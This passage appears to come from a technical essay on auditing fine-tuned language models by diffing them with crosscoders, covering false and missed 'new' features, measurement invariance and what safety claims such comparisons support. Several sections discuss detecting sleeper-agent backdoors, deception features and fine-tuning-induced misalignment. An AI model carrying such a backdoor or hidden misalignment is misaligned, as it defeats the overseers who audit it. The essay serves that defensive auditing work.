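$$\nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^A}{\beta_j^B}$$

A ratio near 0 means the direction is almost absent from the base model when the latent is active, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. The 67% figure for Gemma is the share of chat-only latents with a ratio above 0.6.

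A simplified case in the paper helps to explain what $\beta$ measures. If a latent is either on or off, and the concept is either present with strength $\alpha$ or absent, then

$$\beta=\alpha\cdot P(\text{concept present}\mid\text{latent active})$$

Suppose the chat model has the concept at strength 1 whenever the latent is active. The ratio will be 0.3 if the base model has the concept at strength 0.3 on all the same texts, or if it has the concept at full strength on 30% of them and lacks it on the rest. So a low ratio can mean that fine-tuning strengthened a concept or that it extended the concept to new texts.

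To find out why a latent was mislabelled, the researchers split each model's activations into the part the crosscoder rebuilds and the error it leaves. If shrinkage has removed the base model's vector, the feature remains in the base model's error. If decoupling has occurred, another latent supplies the feature, so it appears in the rebuilt part. They therefore calculate one ratio from the errors, leaving the latent itself out of both models' reconstructions, and another from the rebuilt activations. A latent counts as specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The earlier examples would give these results:

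| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage: true strengths 1.0 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | Not specific to the chat model |
| Decoupling: equal strengths, two latents | 0 | 1 | Not specific to the chat model |
| Feature absent from the base model | 0 | 0 | Specific to the chat model |

The thresholds are a matter of judgement. In the shrinkage example, a feature with a strength of 0.15 in the base model would still count as specific to the chat model. Requiring a ratio of exactly zero wouldn't work either, because a new feature's direction usually overlaps slightly with the direction of some old feature.

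Latent Scaling also assumes that a feature has the same direction in both models. If the base model has a feature at full strength, but fine-tuning rotates its direction until the cosine similarity between old and new is 0.3, the ratio will be about 0.3 and the feature could look mostly new. Minder and colleagues' measurements suggest this could happen. In the crosscoder they recommend, only 61% of shared latents had vectors with a similarity above 0.9. Models from different developers don't have matching coordinates at all, so comparing them requires a test that first translates the direction, such as Jiralerspong and Bricken's exclusivity score.

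### Replacing the penalty with a limit

Minder and colleagues recommend a crosscoder that uses an existing method, BatchTopK, to limit how many latents can be active instead of penalising them. During training, the software scores each latent on each input in a batch of $n$ by multiplying the latent's activation by the combined length of its two vectors. It keeps the activations with the $nk$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each input then has $k$ active latents on average, but a complicated input can have more than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking.

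This rule removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage, because training no longer penalizes length. In the earlier example, the best lengths are the true ones, 1.0 and 0.3, so the latent isn't labelled chat-only. The rule also breaks the tie that allows Latent Decoupling, because one shared latent uses one of the limited places on each text, while two exclusive latents use two.

The researchers trained both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. Three pairs compared a base model with its chat version. Of the other two, one compared a chat model with a version adapted to medicine, and the other compared a reasoning model with a version trained further with reinforcement learning. The table shows how many latents each crosscoder marked as belonging only to the later model, and the share of these that were false, meaning their Latent Scaling ratio was above 0.6.

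| Later model | Penalty: marked as new | False | BatchTopK: marked as new | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

The penalty did worst on the last two pairs, in which both models had already been fine-tuned and the later one had received more specialised training. An auditor who compares successive releases of a model is in a similar position. If few features are truly new, even a modest number of errors can make up most of the list.

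BatchTopK marked far fewer latents as new, so its lower error rate might only have reflected a shorter list. To compare lists of equal length, the researchers compared the penalty crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents with the 3,176 latents from Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder that had the highest relative decoder norms. At every threshold they tried, more of the BatchTopK latents had both ratios below it.

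Their figures also show that decoder norms can miss features under the new rule. At a threshold of 0.2, Latent Scaling identified 301 BatchTopK latents as specific to Gemma's chat version, compared with 13 penalty latents. Decoder norms had marked only 134 BatchTopK latents as new. An auditor who wants a full list of candidates should therefore apply Latent Scaling to every latent, not only those with extreme norms.

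The latents that BatchTopK marked as new were also easier to interpret. One was active when a user stated something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Another responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?" Several concerned different reasons for refusing a request. When the researchers amplified a latent for harmful instructions and asked how to make cheese, the model at first refused because of the knowledge, equipment and safety precautions involved. When they amplified a latent for stereotypes, the model warned about stereotypes before explaining how to make cheese.

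### Testing whether the latents matter

The table relies on Latent Scaling to label latents false, so it can't show that Latent Scaling is right. For independent evidence, Minder and colleagues tested which latents account for the difference in behaviour between Gemma's base and chat models. They took the base model's middle-layer activations, added what selected latents contribute to the chat model, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured, over 512 conversations, how far the next-token predictions diverged from those of the unaltered chat model. A smaller divergence means the selected latents explain more of the difference in behaviour.

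Using all the latents reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens measured, compared with using the base model's activations alone. The two kinds of crosscoder did almost equally well, so the penalty crosscoder had captured about as much of the difference between the models as the other kind. Its main fault was how it divided that difference among latents.

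The researchers ranked each crosscoder's 3,176 latents by relative decoder norm and tested the top and bottom halves separately. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half reduced the divergence over the first nine tokens by 50%, and the bottom half reduced it by only 6%. In the penalty crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. An auditor deciding which of the penalty crosscoder's latents to investigate would have done about as well choosing at random as using decoder norms. Ranking the same latents by Latent Scaling separated the important ones from the rest, and the best half then came close to BatchTopK's result.

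This is good evidence that Latent Scaling finds latents that matter to the chat model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that those latents are new, because a feature that fine-tuning only strengthened would also reduce the divergence.

Many of the new features may also be of little interest to an auditor. About 40% of BatchTopK's chat-only latents were active mainly on the special tokens that mark the start and end of each speaker's turn. Using the chat model's activations at those tokens and the base model's everywhere else worked as well as adding the top half of the latents, or slightly better. Base-model training does little to teach what these markers mean, so some features may be new only because the conversation format is new.

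The crosscoders also failed to reconstruct part of the chat model's activations, and over full responses that part reduced the divergence slightly more than the part they did reconstruct. An auditor therefore can't assume that a crosscoder's list of new latents includes everything fine-tuning added.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025), by three of the same researchers, describes an alternative that leaves out less. It trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder directly on the difference between the two models' activations. This autoencoder recovered 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder, and still recovered 82% with its dictionary cut to 2,304 latents. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) also found that this kind of autoencoder beat a crosscoder at detecting a planted backdoor. The paper's explanation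 is that a crosscoder has to account for everything both models represent about a text, so it devotes little of its capacity to a small change.

A dictionary of activation differences is less useful for checking whether a feature is new, because a difference doesn't show whether the feature's activation was zero in the base model. The auditor has to look at the base model's activations to find out.

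### When a new feature goes unreported

A crosscoder can also make the opposite error and fail to give a new feature its own latent. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, attributes this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent reduces the reconstruction error in two models, while an exclusive latent reduces it in only one. The original penalty is also twice as large for a shared latent, but the net benefit is still double as long as the feature is worth representing at all. Training therefore favours shared latents when there are too few latents for all the features.

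Even with BatchTopK, a shared latent can be favored over an exclusive one that matters more to the model that has it. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. The shared latent is favored because its total reduction is 1.2.

Researchers noticed the problem because latents exclusive to one model were often hard to interpret. In early work on models resembling a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, often in seemingly unrelated contexts. They suspected that training would keep an exclusive latent only if it combined several features.

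To test this idea, they generated artificial activations for two models from features they had defined. In the first test, the models shared 300 features and each had 75 of its own, and the crosscoder had 4,096 latents for these 450 features. Exclusive latents were active about as often as shared ones. In the second test, the models shared 500 features and each had 100 of its own, but the crosscoder had only 1,024 latents for these 700 features. Exclusive latents were now active more often than shared ones, as in the real models. The result supports the explanation, though the second crosscoder still had more latents than features. The researchers believe real dictionaries are much too small for the models they describe, which would make the competition more severe.

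A method that rarely mislabels features as new can still miss most of the new ones, because a new feature may be important to an auditor but rarely active. Representing such a feature reduces the average error very little, so training may give it no latent or combine it with unrelated features in a latent that looks like noise. Kassem and colleagues found that a BatchTopK crosscoder with a limit of 400 active latents identified the trained behaviour in only four of their ten narrowly fine-tuned models.

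Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to reduce the competition by setting aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared and applying only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty to them, so they could represent much of what the models had in common. The remaining exclusive latents activated less often and were easier to interpret. When the researchers compared a sleeper agent with a model trained only to be helpful, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the planted behaviour.

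The preference for shared latents hides some new features, but it evidently also prevents some false ones. Minder and colleagues removed it by having BatchTopK choose the active latents separately for each model instead of by total benefit across both. This produced more chat-only latents, but more of them showed Latent Decoupling, and the number that passed Latent Scaling didn't rise. Dedicated Feature Crosscoders involve a similar trade-off.

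### What to ask for before accepting a novelty claim

An auditor who is told that fine-tuning created a feature should first ask which sparsity rule the crosscoder used. If it was the original penalty, a decoder norm of zero in the base model is almost no evidence that the feature is new. Whichever rule was used, the report should include the latent's Latent Scaling ratios and the thresholds the researchers chose before they looked at the results. It should also state whether any base-only latent points in nearly the same direction, because that would suggest the base model already had the concept.

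The next test is to steer the base model along the supposedly new direction. If it then behaves like the fine-tuned model, its later layers could already respond to that direction, so fine-tuning is less likely to have created the feature from nothing. This happened with several of Kassem and colleagues' models, described in the previous section. For the models trained on bad advice, the researchers concluded that the base model already had the capability for misaligned behaviour but that it was normally inactive. The result was less clear for the model that had learned to prefer cats. On general questions, steering the base model made it talk more about several kinds of animals, including dogs and dolphins, but did not produce a clear preference for cats. Fine-tuning may have built a specific preference on a more general representation, in which case neither "new" nor "old" describes the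 feature well.

Steering the fine-tuned model is also worthwhile, because a latent can belong mainly to that model without affecting its behaviour. Kassem and colleagues examined three latents in each model, and usually only the top one influenced the trained behaviour.

An auditor needs two kinds of control to measure how reliable the whole procedure is, which checks on a single latent don't show. The first is a pair of models with no relevant difference, such as two copies fine-tuned on different samples of ordinary text. Any latent reported as new and relevant in this pair is a false alarm. The second is a model with a planted feature that the base model is known to lack, which shows how often the procedure misses a real feature. The planted feature should be about as rare as the one the auditor is worried about, since a crosscoder is more likely to find a common feature. The auditor should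 also check whether the reported latent reappears when the crosscoder is trained with another random seed.

### New features and old features in new contexts

A latent could pass all these tests and still represent an old concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish latents that are "truly novel" from existing ones that have become active in different contexts. A crosscoder calculates one activation for each latent from both models together, so it doesn't show when each model uses the latent. In the earlier example of a toxic persona, the crosscoder needed a second latent for advice because only the fine-tuned model represented the persona in that context. Latent Scaling wouldn't reveal that this second latent represents an old concept, because it uses only texts on which the latent is active. The ratios would be near zero even though the base model represents the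 same persona in stories about villains.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that this may be common. They found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in the base and fine-tuned models, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have removed almost exactly as many features as it added. The researchers reproduced the pattern with artificial models that had the same features but often used them at different times. The crosscoder still represented those features as exclusive to one model or the other. Other crosscoders, including Minder and colleagues', haven't shown nearly equal numbers, so differences in use can't be the whole explanation.

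*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* offers a partial solution, which it calls the swap readout. The paper studies small reasoning models, called students, that learn from another model's token-by-token assessment of their answers. Its crosscoders have three inputs: the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher. To see which features one version of the student uses, the researchers put that version's activations into both student inputs and leave the teacher's unchanged. They then do the same with the other version. Apart from a rescaling of the activations, the change in latent $j$'s input is

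$$(w_j^A+w_j^B)\cdot(x_B-x_A)$$

where $w_j^A$ and $w_j^B$ are the latent's encoder vectors for the student before and after training. The teacher's contribution cancels. A latent can therefore become active or inactive only because the student's own activations have changed, and the researchers can count how often each version uses it.

In three experiments, every latent that was active on at least ten of 3 million tokens in one version of the student was also active in the other. More than 98% of the frequently used latents changed in frequency by less than 20%. With one teacher, a latent for "Wait" became active 35% less often, and a latent for "maybe" and "perhaps" became active 42% more often. An auditor with these figures could report that training had changed how often the student used existing features, a kind of claim that decoder norms can't support.

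The method is less suited to showing that training added nothing. It can count only latents the crosscoder has learned, and these crosscoders used BatchTopK, which favours shared latents, so a new feature that was rarely active might have had no latent to count. The activations of the two versions of the student also differed by only 7% to 12% of their length. After heavier fine-tuning, the models' coordinates might no longer match well enough to substitute one version's activations for the other's.

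## Whether a shared dictionary brings the realist assumption back

Comparative claims are appealing partly because auditors can make them without deciding whether a network's features are real. But an auditor who says that fine-tuning strengthened one feature or added another has to describe both models with the same dictionary of features, and the choice of dictionary affects the answer. For example, when Lewis Smith's imaginary model learns a fourth colour, an auditor will count one new feature or three, depending on the dictionary.

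### The objection

Nobody seems to have published this objection as a single argument, but one can assemble it from points that several researchers have made:

1. To say how two models' features differ, an auditor has to describe both models with one shared dictionary.
2. Many shared dictionaries describe the models about equally well, and they give different lists of differences.
3. When equally good dictionaries give different lists, a difference on one list is a fact about the models only if that dictionary is the right one.
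4. Only a realist about features thinks that one dictionary is the right one.

It follows that only a realist can treat a difference in features as a fact about the models.

An auditor who trains a separate dictionary for each model to avoid the first premise still can't compare the dictionaries without a rule for deciding which latents correspond. Applying that rule combines the two dictionaries into a shared one.

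A small example supports the second premise. Suppose that on some text model A's activations are $(3,1)$ and model B's are $(3,2)$. One dictionary has a latent for caution along $(1,0)$ and another latent along $(0,1)$. With this dictionary, caution is 3 in both models, and only the other latent has changed. A rival dictionary also has a latent for caution along $(1,0)$, but its second latent lies along $(1,1)$:

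$$x_A=2\,(1,0)+1\,(1,1),\qquad x_B=1\,(1,0)+2\,(1,1)$$

Caution has now fallen from 2 to 1. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations exactly, each using two latents. Other texts might favour one dictionary. If many texts had activations along $(1,1)$ alone, the rival dictionary could describe each with one latent instead of two. Peng and colleagues base their case for realism on evidence of this kind, but nobody has yet found a dictionary that is clearly the best for large language models.

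In practice, technical choices can decide whether a feature counts as exclusive to one model. One such choice is the form of the sparsity penalty. The original penalty can split a shared feature into two exclusive latents, an effect called Latent Decoupling. Researchers also choose the boundary between shared and exclusive latents. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* counts latents with relative decoder norms between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared, while *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) estimates the boundaries from the distribution of the norms.

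Whether a latent counts as specific to one model also depends on how much text is tested. *SharedSAE* trains one dictionary for four small models from different developers and classes a latent as specific if it is active on at least 0.1% of tokens in only one model. Of the latents that were specific on a sample of 20,000 tokens, only 22% were still specific on 100,000. Another 36% were shared, and the rest fell below the threshold in every model.

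Philosophers had a similar argument about meaning in the 1990s. Paul Churchland hoped to replace the problematic idea that two people's concepts have the same meaning with the idea that they are similar because they lie close together in a space of properties. Fodor and Lepore (1999) argued in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that similarity has the same problem as sameness. Things are always similar in some respect, so two people's concepts can be compared only if the same dimensions apply to both. If one person thinks of Nebraska as a thousand miles from Guadalajara and another has never heard of Guadalajara, Churchland's theory doesn't determine how similar their concepts of Nebraska are. A crosscoder supplies common dimensions for two models, but Fodor and Lepore also ask what makes one choice of dimensions correct, and that question applies to the crosscoder's latents too.

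### When comparing takes more than measuring

Psychologists who compare groups of people have a name for what the auditor needs. A test has measurement invariance if it works the same way in every group. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI models tests designed for people, quotes a definition by Meredith from 1993:

$$F(X\mid \xi=y,\;g)=F(X\mid \xi=y)$$

Here $X$ is the test score, $\xi$ is the trait the test is meant to measure, and $g$ is the group. People with the same level of the trait should have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group.

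Suppose that models A and B both represent deception with a true strength of 2. The auditor's method multiplies the true strength by 1.0 in A and by 1.5 in B. The readings differ by

$$1.5\times2-1.0\times2=1$$

although the models don't differ at all. An auditor who studied only B would avoid this mistake. If B's reading rose from 3 on one text to 4.5 on another, the auditor could correctly conclude that B represented deception more strongly on the second text, because the multiplier, or gain, is the same for both. In this respect, comparing two models requires a stronger assumption than studying one.

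Unequal gains can easily arise. In *SharedSAE*, the typical length of an activation differs between models by a factor of about a thousand, so researchers have to rescale the activations before one dictionary can serve all the models. If they divide each model's activations by their average length, and B's are two thirds as long as A's, a feature with the same strength in both will appear 1.5 times as strong in B. This might not be an error, because language models usually rescale activations before a layer uses them, so behaviour may depend on a feature's strength relative to the rest of the activation. The auditor has to decide whether the report is about absolute or relative strength.

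Psychologists distinguish several levels of invariance. If a reading is $a+g\,t$, where $t$ is the true value, $a$ is an offset and $g$ is now the gain, the levels described in *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of water and energy saving, amount to the following:

| Level | What must match between groups | What one can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which trait | Only the general structure |
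| Metric | Also the gains | How strongly the trait is related to other things |
| Scalar | Also the offsets | Average levels of the trait |

Difference-in-differences cancels unequal offsets but requires equal gains. If the true values are 0 on honest texts and 2 on deceptive ones in both models, gains of 1.0 and 1.5 produce a false difference of $(3-0)-(2-0)=1$.

A test designed for one population can fail badly in another. Questionnaires often include reversed items, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", so people who score high on one set tend to score low on the other. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports correlations between the two sets of −0.69 to −0.82 in humans and +0.61 to +0.81 in language models. The models tend to agree with both a statement and its opposite, so comparing their average scores with people's would mostly measure that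 tendency.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to require invariance. *GYROval* describes a dispute in which Christian Welzel, who created a widely used index of "emancipative values", rejects strict invariance as a requirement, while Meuleman and colleagues reply that violations distort the conclusions. Sokolov found that Welzel's index isn't invariant across countries, although one part of it, on attitudes to matters such as abortion, is. Similarly, one latent may work the same way in two models even if most of the dictionary doesn't, so it makes sense for an auditor to test the latents in the report individually.

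Measurement invariance strengthens the objection in one respect. Its definition refers to a trait $\xi$ that exists in both groups independently of the test, which is close to what a realist believes about features. An instrumentalist needs a substitute for that trait, such as the claim that equal readings in the two models predict equal rates of deceptive answers. This claim has to be tested in both models, and few comparisons of latents do that.

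### Pure insertion

Brain researchers ran into another problem with subtraction. To find the region responsible for a mental process, they scanned people during one task that involved the process and another that didn't, then subtracted the second scan from the first. This assumes "pure insertion", meaning that adding a process doesn't change the others. Karl Friston and colleagues rejected the assumption in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996). In their experiment, retrieving an object's name didn't by itself activate a region at the base of the temporal lobe, but it strongly altered that region's response to recognising the object. Later research reported by Case Western Reserve University also found the assumption false.

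Fine-tuning can have the same kind of effect. Suppose a latent for flattery reads 1 in A and 3 in B on chats, but 1 in both models on letters. An auditor who looked only at chats would report that fine-tuning had strengthened flattery by 2. Looking at both kinds of text gives

$$(3-1)-(1-1)=2$$

so the whole increase depends on the chat format. Friston and colleagues recommend factorial designs, which cross every condition with every other, for exactly this reason. They are much cheaper to run on language models than on people.

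Even with a factorial design, an interaction can be described in more than one way. Suppose that in B the chat format and flattery together produce an extra vector $w$ that neither produces alone. A crosscoder rebuilds activations by adding up the contributions of its latents, so it needs a separate latent for $w$, with a vector of length zero in A. An auditor might then report that B has a new feature, but they could equally say that two old features have begun to interact.

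Friston (1998), in *Imaging neuroscience*, accepts a similar ambiguity about the brain. A region that responds more to words than to meaningless strings of letters might be an area for word forms, or it might respond to any letters and respond more strongly when the person silently sounds out a word. If we posit a further mental component that combines vision and sound, this interaction would count as that component's own activity. More data can establish that an interaction exists, but calling it a component seems to be partly a choice of vocabulary.

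### Keeping what survives a change of dictionary

An auditor can answer that a dictionary is only a coordinate system. The grid on a map is a convention, but the distance between two towns isn't. In the example of the two rival dictionaries, the auditors disagreed about caution but agreed about the difference between the models:

$$1\,(0,1)=-1\,(1,0)+1\,(1,1)=(0,1)$$

Auditors could limit themselves to claims that hold under every dictionary that meets an agreed standard, such as a maximum reconstruction error with a given number of active latents. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly recommends that when the evidence supports several explanations equally, researchers report all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

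How much survives depends heavily on which dictionaries the auditor includes. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 8,192 latents on a very small research model, using three seeds and varying how many latents could be active at once. With 64 active latents, 64% of the dictionary had a close match in both other runs. This fell to 56% with 128 active latents and 3% with 256. Most latents at the 256 setting were rarely or never active, but even among the regularly active ones, only about 16% were stable. An auditor who kept only the stable latents would have about 5,300 at the 64 setting and 280 at the 256 setting.

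The auditor has therefore replaced the choice of one dictionary with the choice of a set. If the standard for including dictionaries is too loose, almost no claims will survive, and if it is too narrow, almost all will. An instrumentalist can accept this and choose a standard for practical reasons, stating it before looking at the results, but the surviving claims then hold relative to that standard.

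Agreement between dictionaries can also come from the method. *Aligned Training* (2026) mentions a type of autoencoder that seemed unusually stable across runs, but only because the runs shared their starting values. *SharedSAE* has a related problem because its training rewards latents from one model for rebuilding the activations of the others. In an early version, the typical correlation between two models' activations of the same latent was 0.87 with this reward and 0.70 without it. The 0.70 correlation is better evidence that the models have something in common, although they still shared other parts of the training procedure.

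When individual latents don't survive, the region they occupy may, as Gerasimov and colleagues found. An auditor could then report that fine-tuning had changed activations within that region. This claim would be robust but would rule out little, because the region's effective size, by the researchers' measure, was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500 out of 768.

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from many runs and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it rebuilt activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary. A realist could see this as progress towards the right list, but the further training made some latents less reproducible. This suggests that unstable directions help rebuild activations, and that a list of only the most recurrent latents leaves something out.

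Retraining large dictionaries many times takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict a latent's stability from a single run. Given one stable and one unstable latent, their classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time with 64 active latents, and 71% with 256. Latents with close neighbours in the dictionary were more stable than isolated ones, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Auditors could use such a classifier to decide which latents to check first, but it only predicts whether a latent will survive a change of seed, not a change of penalty or dictionary size.

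In the comparison of Qwen and Llama, the broad difference over Chinese politics reappeared more reliably than the narrower political latents. There is therefore more reason to treat that difference as a fact about the models than to treat any particular latent, or the number of latents on the list, as one.

### Testing causes without settling units

Causal tests give an auditor a more direct answer because an intervention changes the model's activations, not the dictionary. To undo the change in the earlier example, the auditor subtracts $(0,1)$ from B's activations. This means lowering a single latent by 1 in one dictionary, and lowering one latent by 1 and raising caution by 1 in the other. Since the intervention is the same in both cases, it must have the same effect on behaviour.

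This works only if the auditor specifies the whole vector. Suppose each auditor instead subtracts 1 from the latent that rose. One changes B's activations from $(3,2)$ to $(3,1)$, which matches A, while the other changes them to $(2,1)$, which matches neither model. They may see different changes in behaviour and draw different conclusions about what fine-tuning did. Reports of steering experiments should give the direction and the amount, since the name of a latent doesn't determine either.

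A successful intervention also doesn't show that the auditor has found the model's own units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that incompatible explanations can pass the same causal tests, and that nobody knows in advance which further interventions will distinguish between them.

Lindsey and colleagues give a related warning about crosscoders. As researchers go from neurons to the latents of one model, and then to latents shared across layers or models, they are "progressively moving away from the literal, surface-level model". One can make the more abstract description exact by adding back whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild:

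$$x=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j+e(x)$$

But this is true of any dictionary, however bad, because $e(x)$ is defined as the remainder. Exactness is therefore no reason to prefer one dictionary to another. Lindsey and colleagues caution that a causal account built from latents that span several layers probably differs from what happens in the underlying model, though they think simpler descriptions may well be worth that discrepancy. The safest course for an auditor is to use the dictionary to find a candidate and then test it on the model's actual activations, with $e(x)$ included.

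Such tests have to be run on both models, because a shared latent can respond to the same texts in two models without doing the same thing in each. In *SharedSAE*, scores for how well a written description fitted a latent's activations had a correlation of about 0.9 between models, but scores for the latents' effects on output had a correlation of only 0.48. The paper concludes that its latents share meaning more than they share function. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found the differences they expected with their crosscoders, but they say it remains to be established whether these are differences in how the models process information or more superficial differences in representation.

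### Naming the dictionary

The simplest answer to the objection is to name the dictionary in the claim. The claim "In this crosscoder, latent 4,017 has a relative decoder norm of 0.9" is true or false whether or not features are real. Two auditors with different crosscoders can then report different results without contradicting each other, just as two people can report different numbers for a temperature if one uses Celsius and the other Fahrenheit.

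Unlike the two temperature scales, two dictionaries may have no formula that converts one reading into the other. A regulator who receives both reports can't easily tell whether they agree. The claim is also of little use to anyone who wants to learn about the models rather than the crosscoder.

Fixing one dictionary as a standard would help auditors compare releases. Statistics offices measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods each month. The figures are comparable because the basket stays the same, even though nobody thinks it is the one true list of goods. An auditor could likewise apply a reference atlas, or the base model's dictionary, to every new release. But statisticians have to revise the basket as people start to buy new things, and a frozen dictionary would also become outdated because it has no latent for anything new.

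Naming the dictionary specifies which of the many possible dictionaries the auditor used, but it doesn't establish measurement invariance, which requires the dictionary to measure both models on the same scale. Suppose models A and B represent deception equally strongly, but the dictionary has a gain of 1.0 in A and 1.5 in B. The auditor can truthfully report a higher reading in B, but it would be wrong to conclude that B represents deception more strongly.

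### Real relations, conventional units

Structural realism offers a compromise. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, defines it as the view that structures exist independently in nature and that science discovers them. The philosopher John Worrall proposed a version in 1989 to explain how science can progress even though scientists keep abandoning the entities in their theories. The mathematical structure of an old theory often carries over to the new one. Applied to networks, this view would mean that the division into features is conventional but the relations between activations are real. Culcu looked for structural realism in five machine learning papers and found it in none, though a sample of five classified by one person is weak evidence about the field.

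Distances between texts are a natural candidate for the real relations. Laakso and Cottrell, whose work Churchland used in his reply to Fodor and Lepore, compared networks by measuring how far apart each network placed the same items. If B's activations are a rotated version of A's, with $R$ as the rotation, then for any two texts $i$ and $j$

$$\|Rx_i-Rx_j\|=\|x_i-x_j\|$$

The distances are the same in both models, even if every activation differs. An auditor can therefore compare distances in unrelated models without using a dictionary or matching their neurons.

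Fodor and Lepore argued that even a perfect way to match the states of two networks wouldn't show that matching states meant the same thing. Later work by Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues supports their caution. It shows how a neuroscience method that compares systems by the patterns of similarity among their states can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about mechanism.

The choice of items also matters. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared 27 representations of vowels across 15 languages. Changing which categories they compared, but not how many, shifted the gap between two representations by more than twice the effect they were trying to measure. Their rankings of models held up under such changes, but their rankings of languages did not. The structural realist doesn't have to choose a dictionary, but still has to choose the texts and the relations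 that matter. Rankings that hold up under different choices are the best candidates for facts about the models.

The compromise also rules out much of what auditors want to say. A table of distances can show that B separates honest from deceptive texts more sharply than A does, but not that B has a feature A lacks, because this kind of structural realist doesn't think features are countable units.

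### Which claims still need realism

The objection is weakest at its third premise. When equally good dictionaries disagree about a difference between the models, an auditor needs a reason to trust one of them. But dictionaries that disagree about most differences may still agree about one, and no dictionary has to be privileged for that difference to be a fact about the models. How much realism an auditor needs therefore depends on the claim.

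| Claim | Best answer to the objection | Realism that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs differ | The comparison uses no dictionary | None about features |
| Activations differ along a direction | The difference is the same under every dictionary | None about features, but the models' neurons must correspond |
| The direction causes the difference in behaviour | An intervention on the full vector | Realism about causes only |
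| A latent weighs more in one model | Naming the dictionary, or survival across dictionaries together with a test of invariance | None for the named reading, but "B represents deception more strongly" needs a quantity that both models share |
| Novelty | None is complete | Realism about the feature in question |
| No change | Naming the dictionary, for a limited claim only | Realism about everything relevant |

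The claim that a latent weighs more in one model is the hardest to classify because auditors use it in two ways. Sometimes it describes the crosscoder, and then it doesn't require realism. When auditors use it to describe how strongly the models represent deception, they need evidence that the difference persists with a different dictionary and that the latent works the same way in both models. With that evidence, an instrumentalist can say that the latent predicts deception equally well in A and B and is higher in B. A realist would add that the latent is a feature of the models, but the auditor's conclusion doesn't depend on this.

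Claims of novelty are different because they depend on what counts as one feature. An auditor can report that every acceptable dictionary included a latent for some concept in B and that none included one in A. This is strong evidence of a change in the models, but an old feature in a new context, or two old features that now interact, could produce the same result. To say that fine-tuning created a feature, the auditor has to assume that a new feature really differs from these alternatives, and that there is a correct way to divide this part of the model's activity into features. This is realism about one feature, which is much easier to defend than the view that a whole dictionary is correct. The auditor has fair reason to accept it if the latent recurs under different seeds, sizes and penalties, and has its own effect on behaviour.

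Realism about a few well-tested features isn't enough to support a claim that no relevant feature changed, because the change might involve a feature that no dictionary has isolated. Agreement among several dictionaries doesn't help much, since all of them may miss the same rare feature. An auditor who doesn't want to assume that the dictionaries list every feature can say that no difference above a stated size appeared in the named dictionaries on the named texts.

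## From "nothing alarming changed" to "the model is safe"

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it is safe, not whether it resembles its predecessor. Suppose an auditor has compared the two and found no alarming difference. To conclude that the new model is safe, the developer needs three further premises:

1. The reference model is safe.
2. The comparison would have caught any harmful change.
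3. No harmless change combines with something already in the model to cause harm.

The first premise is an absolute claim, and comparing the two models can't establish it, because a problem they share cancels out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the reference is unsafe and, independently, a 20% chance that the update made a harmful change. The comparison catches 90% of harmful changes and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a harmful change is

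$$\frac{0.2\times0.1}{0.2\times0.1+0.8}\approx 2.4\%$$

If we ignore the third premise, the new model is then safe with a probability of $0.9\times0.976$, or about 88%. A perfect comparison would raise this only to 90%, because nearly all the doubt is about the reference.

The third premise is easy to overlook. Suppose model A knows how to break into computer systems but gives up on difficult tasks, and training makes model B more persistent. An auditor may see nothing alarming, because persistence is welcome and the knowledge is old, but B can finish attacks that A would have abandoned. Similarly, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the best-aligned model it had trained, but still judged the risk from misalignment to be higher than for earlier models. It warned that the rare misaligned actions of such a capable model can be very concerning. For example, if a model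 misbehaves half as often but does four times the damage each time, the expected damage doubles.

Safety engineers also argue that a new system is safe by comparing it with an older one. The course notes *Use of reference system* require that the older system has proved acceptably safe in use, that the new one operates under similar conditions, and that it adopts the older one's safety measures. These last two requirements matter for language models too. A model that was safe in a chat window may not be safe once it can send email and spend money.

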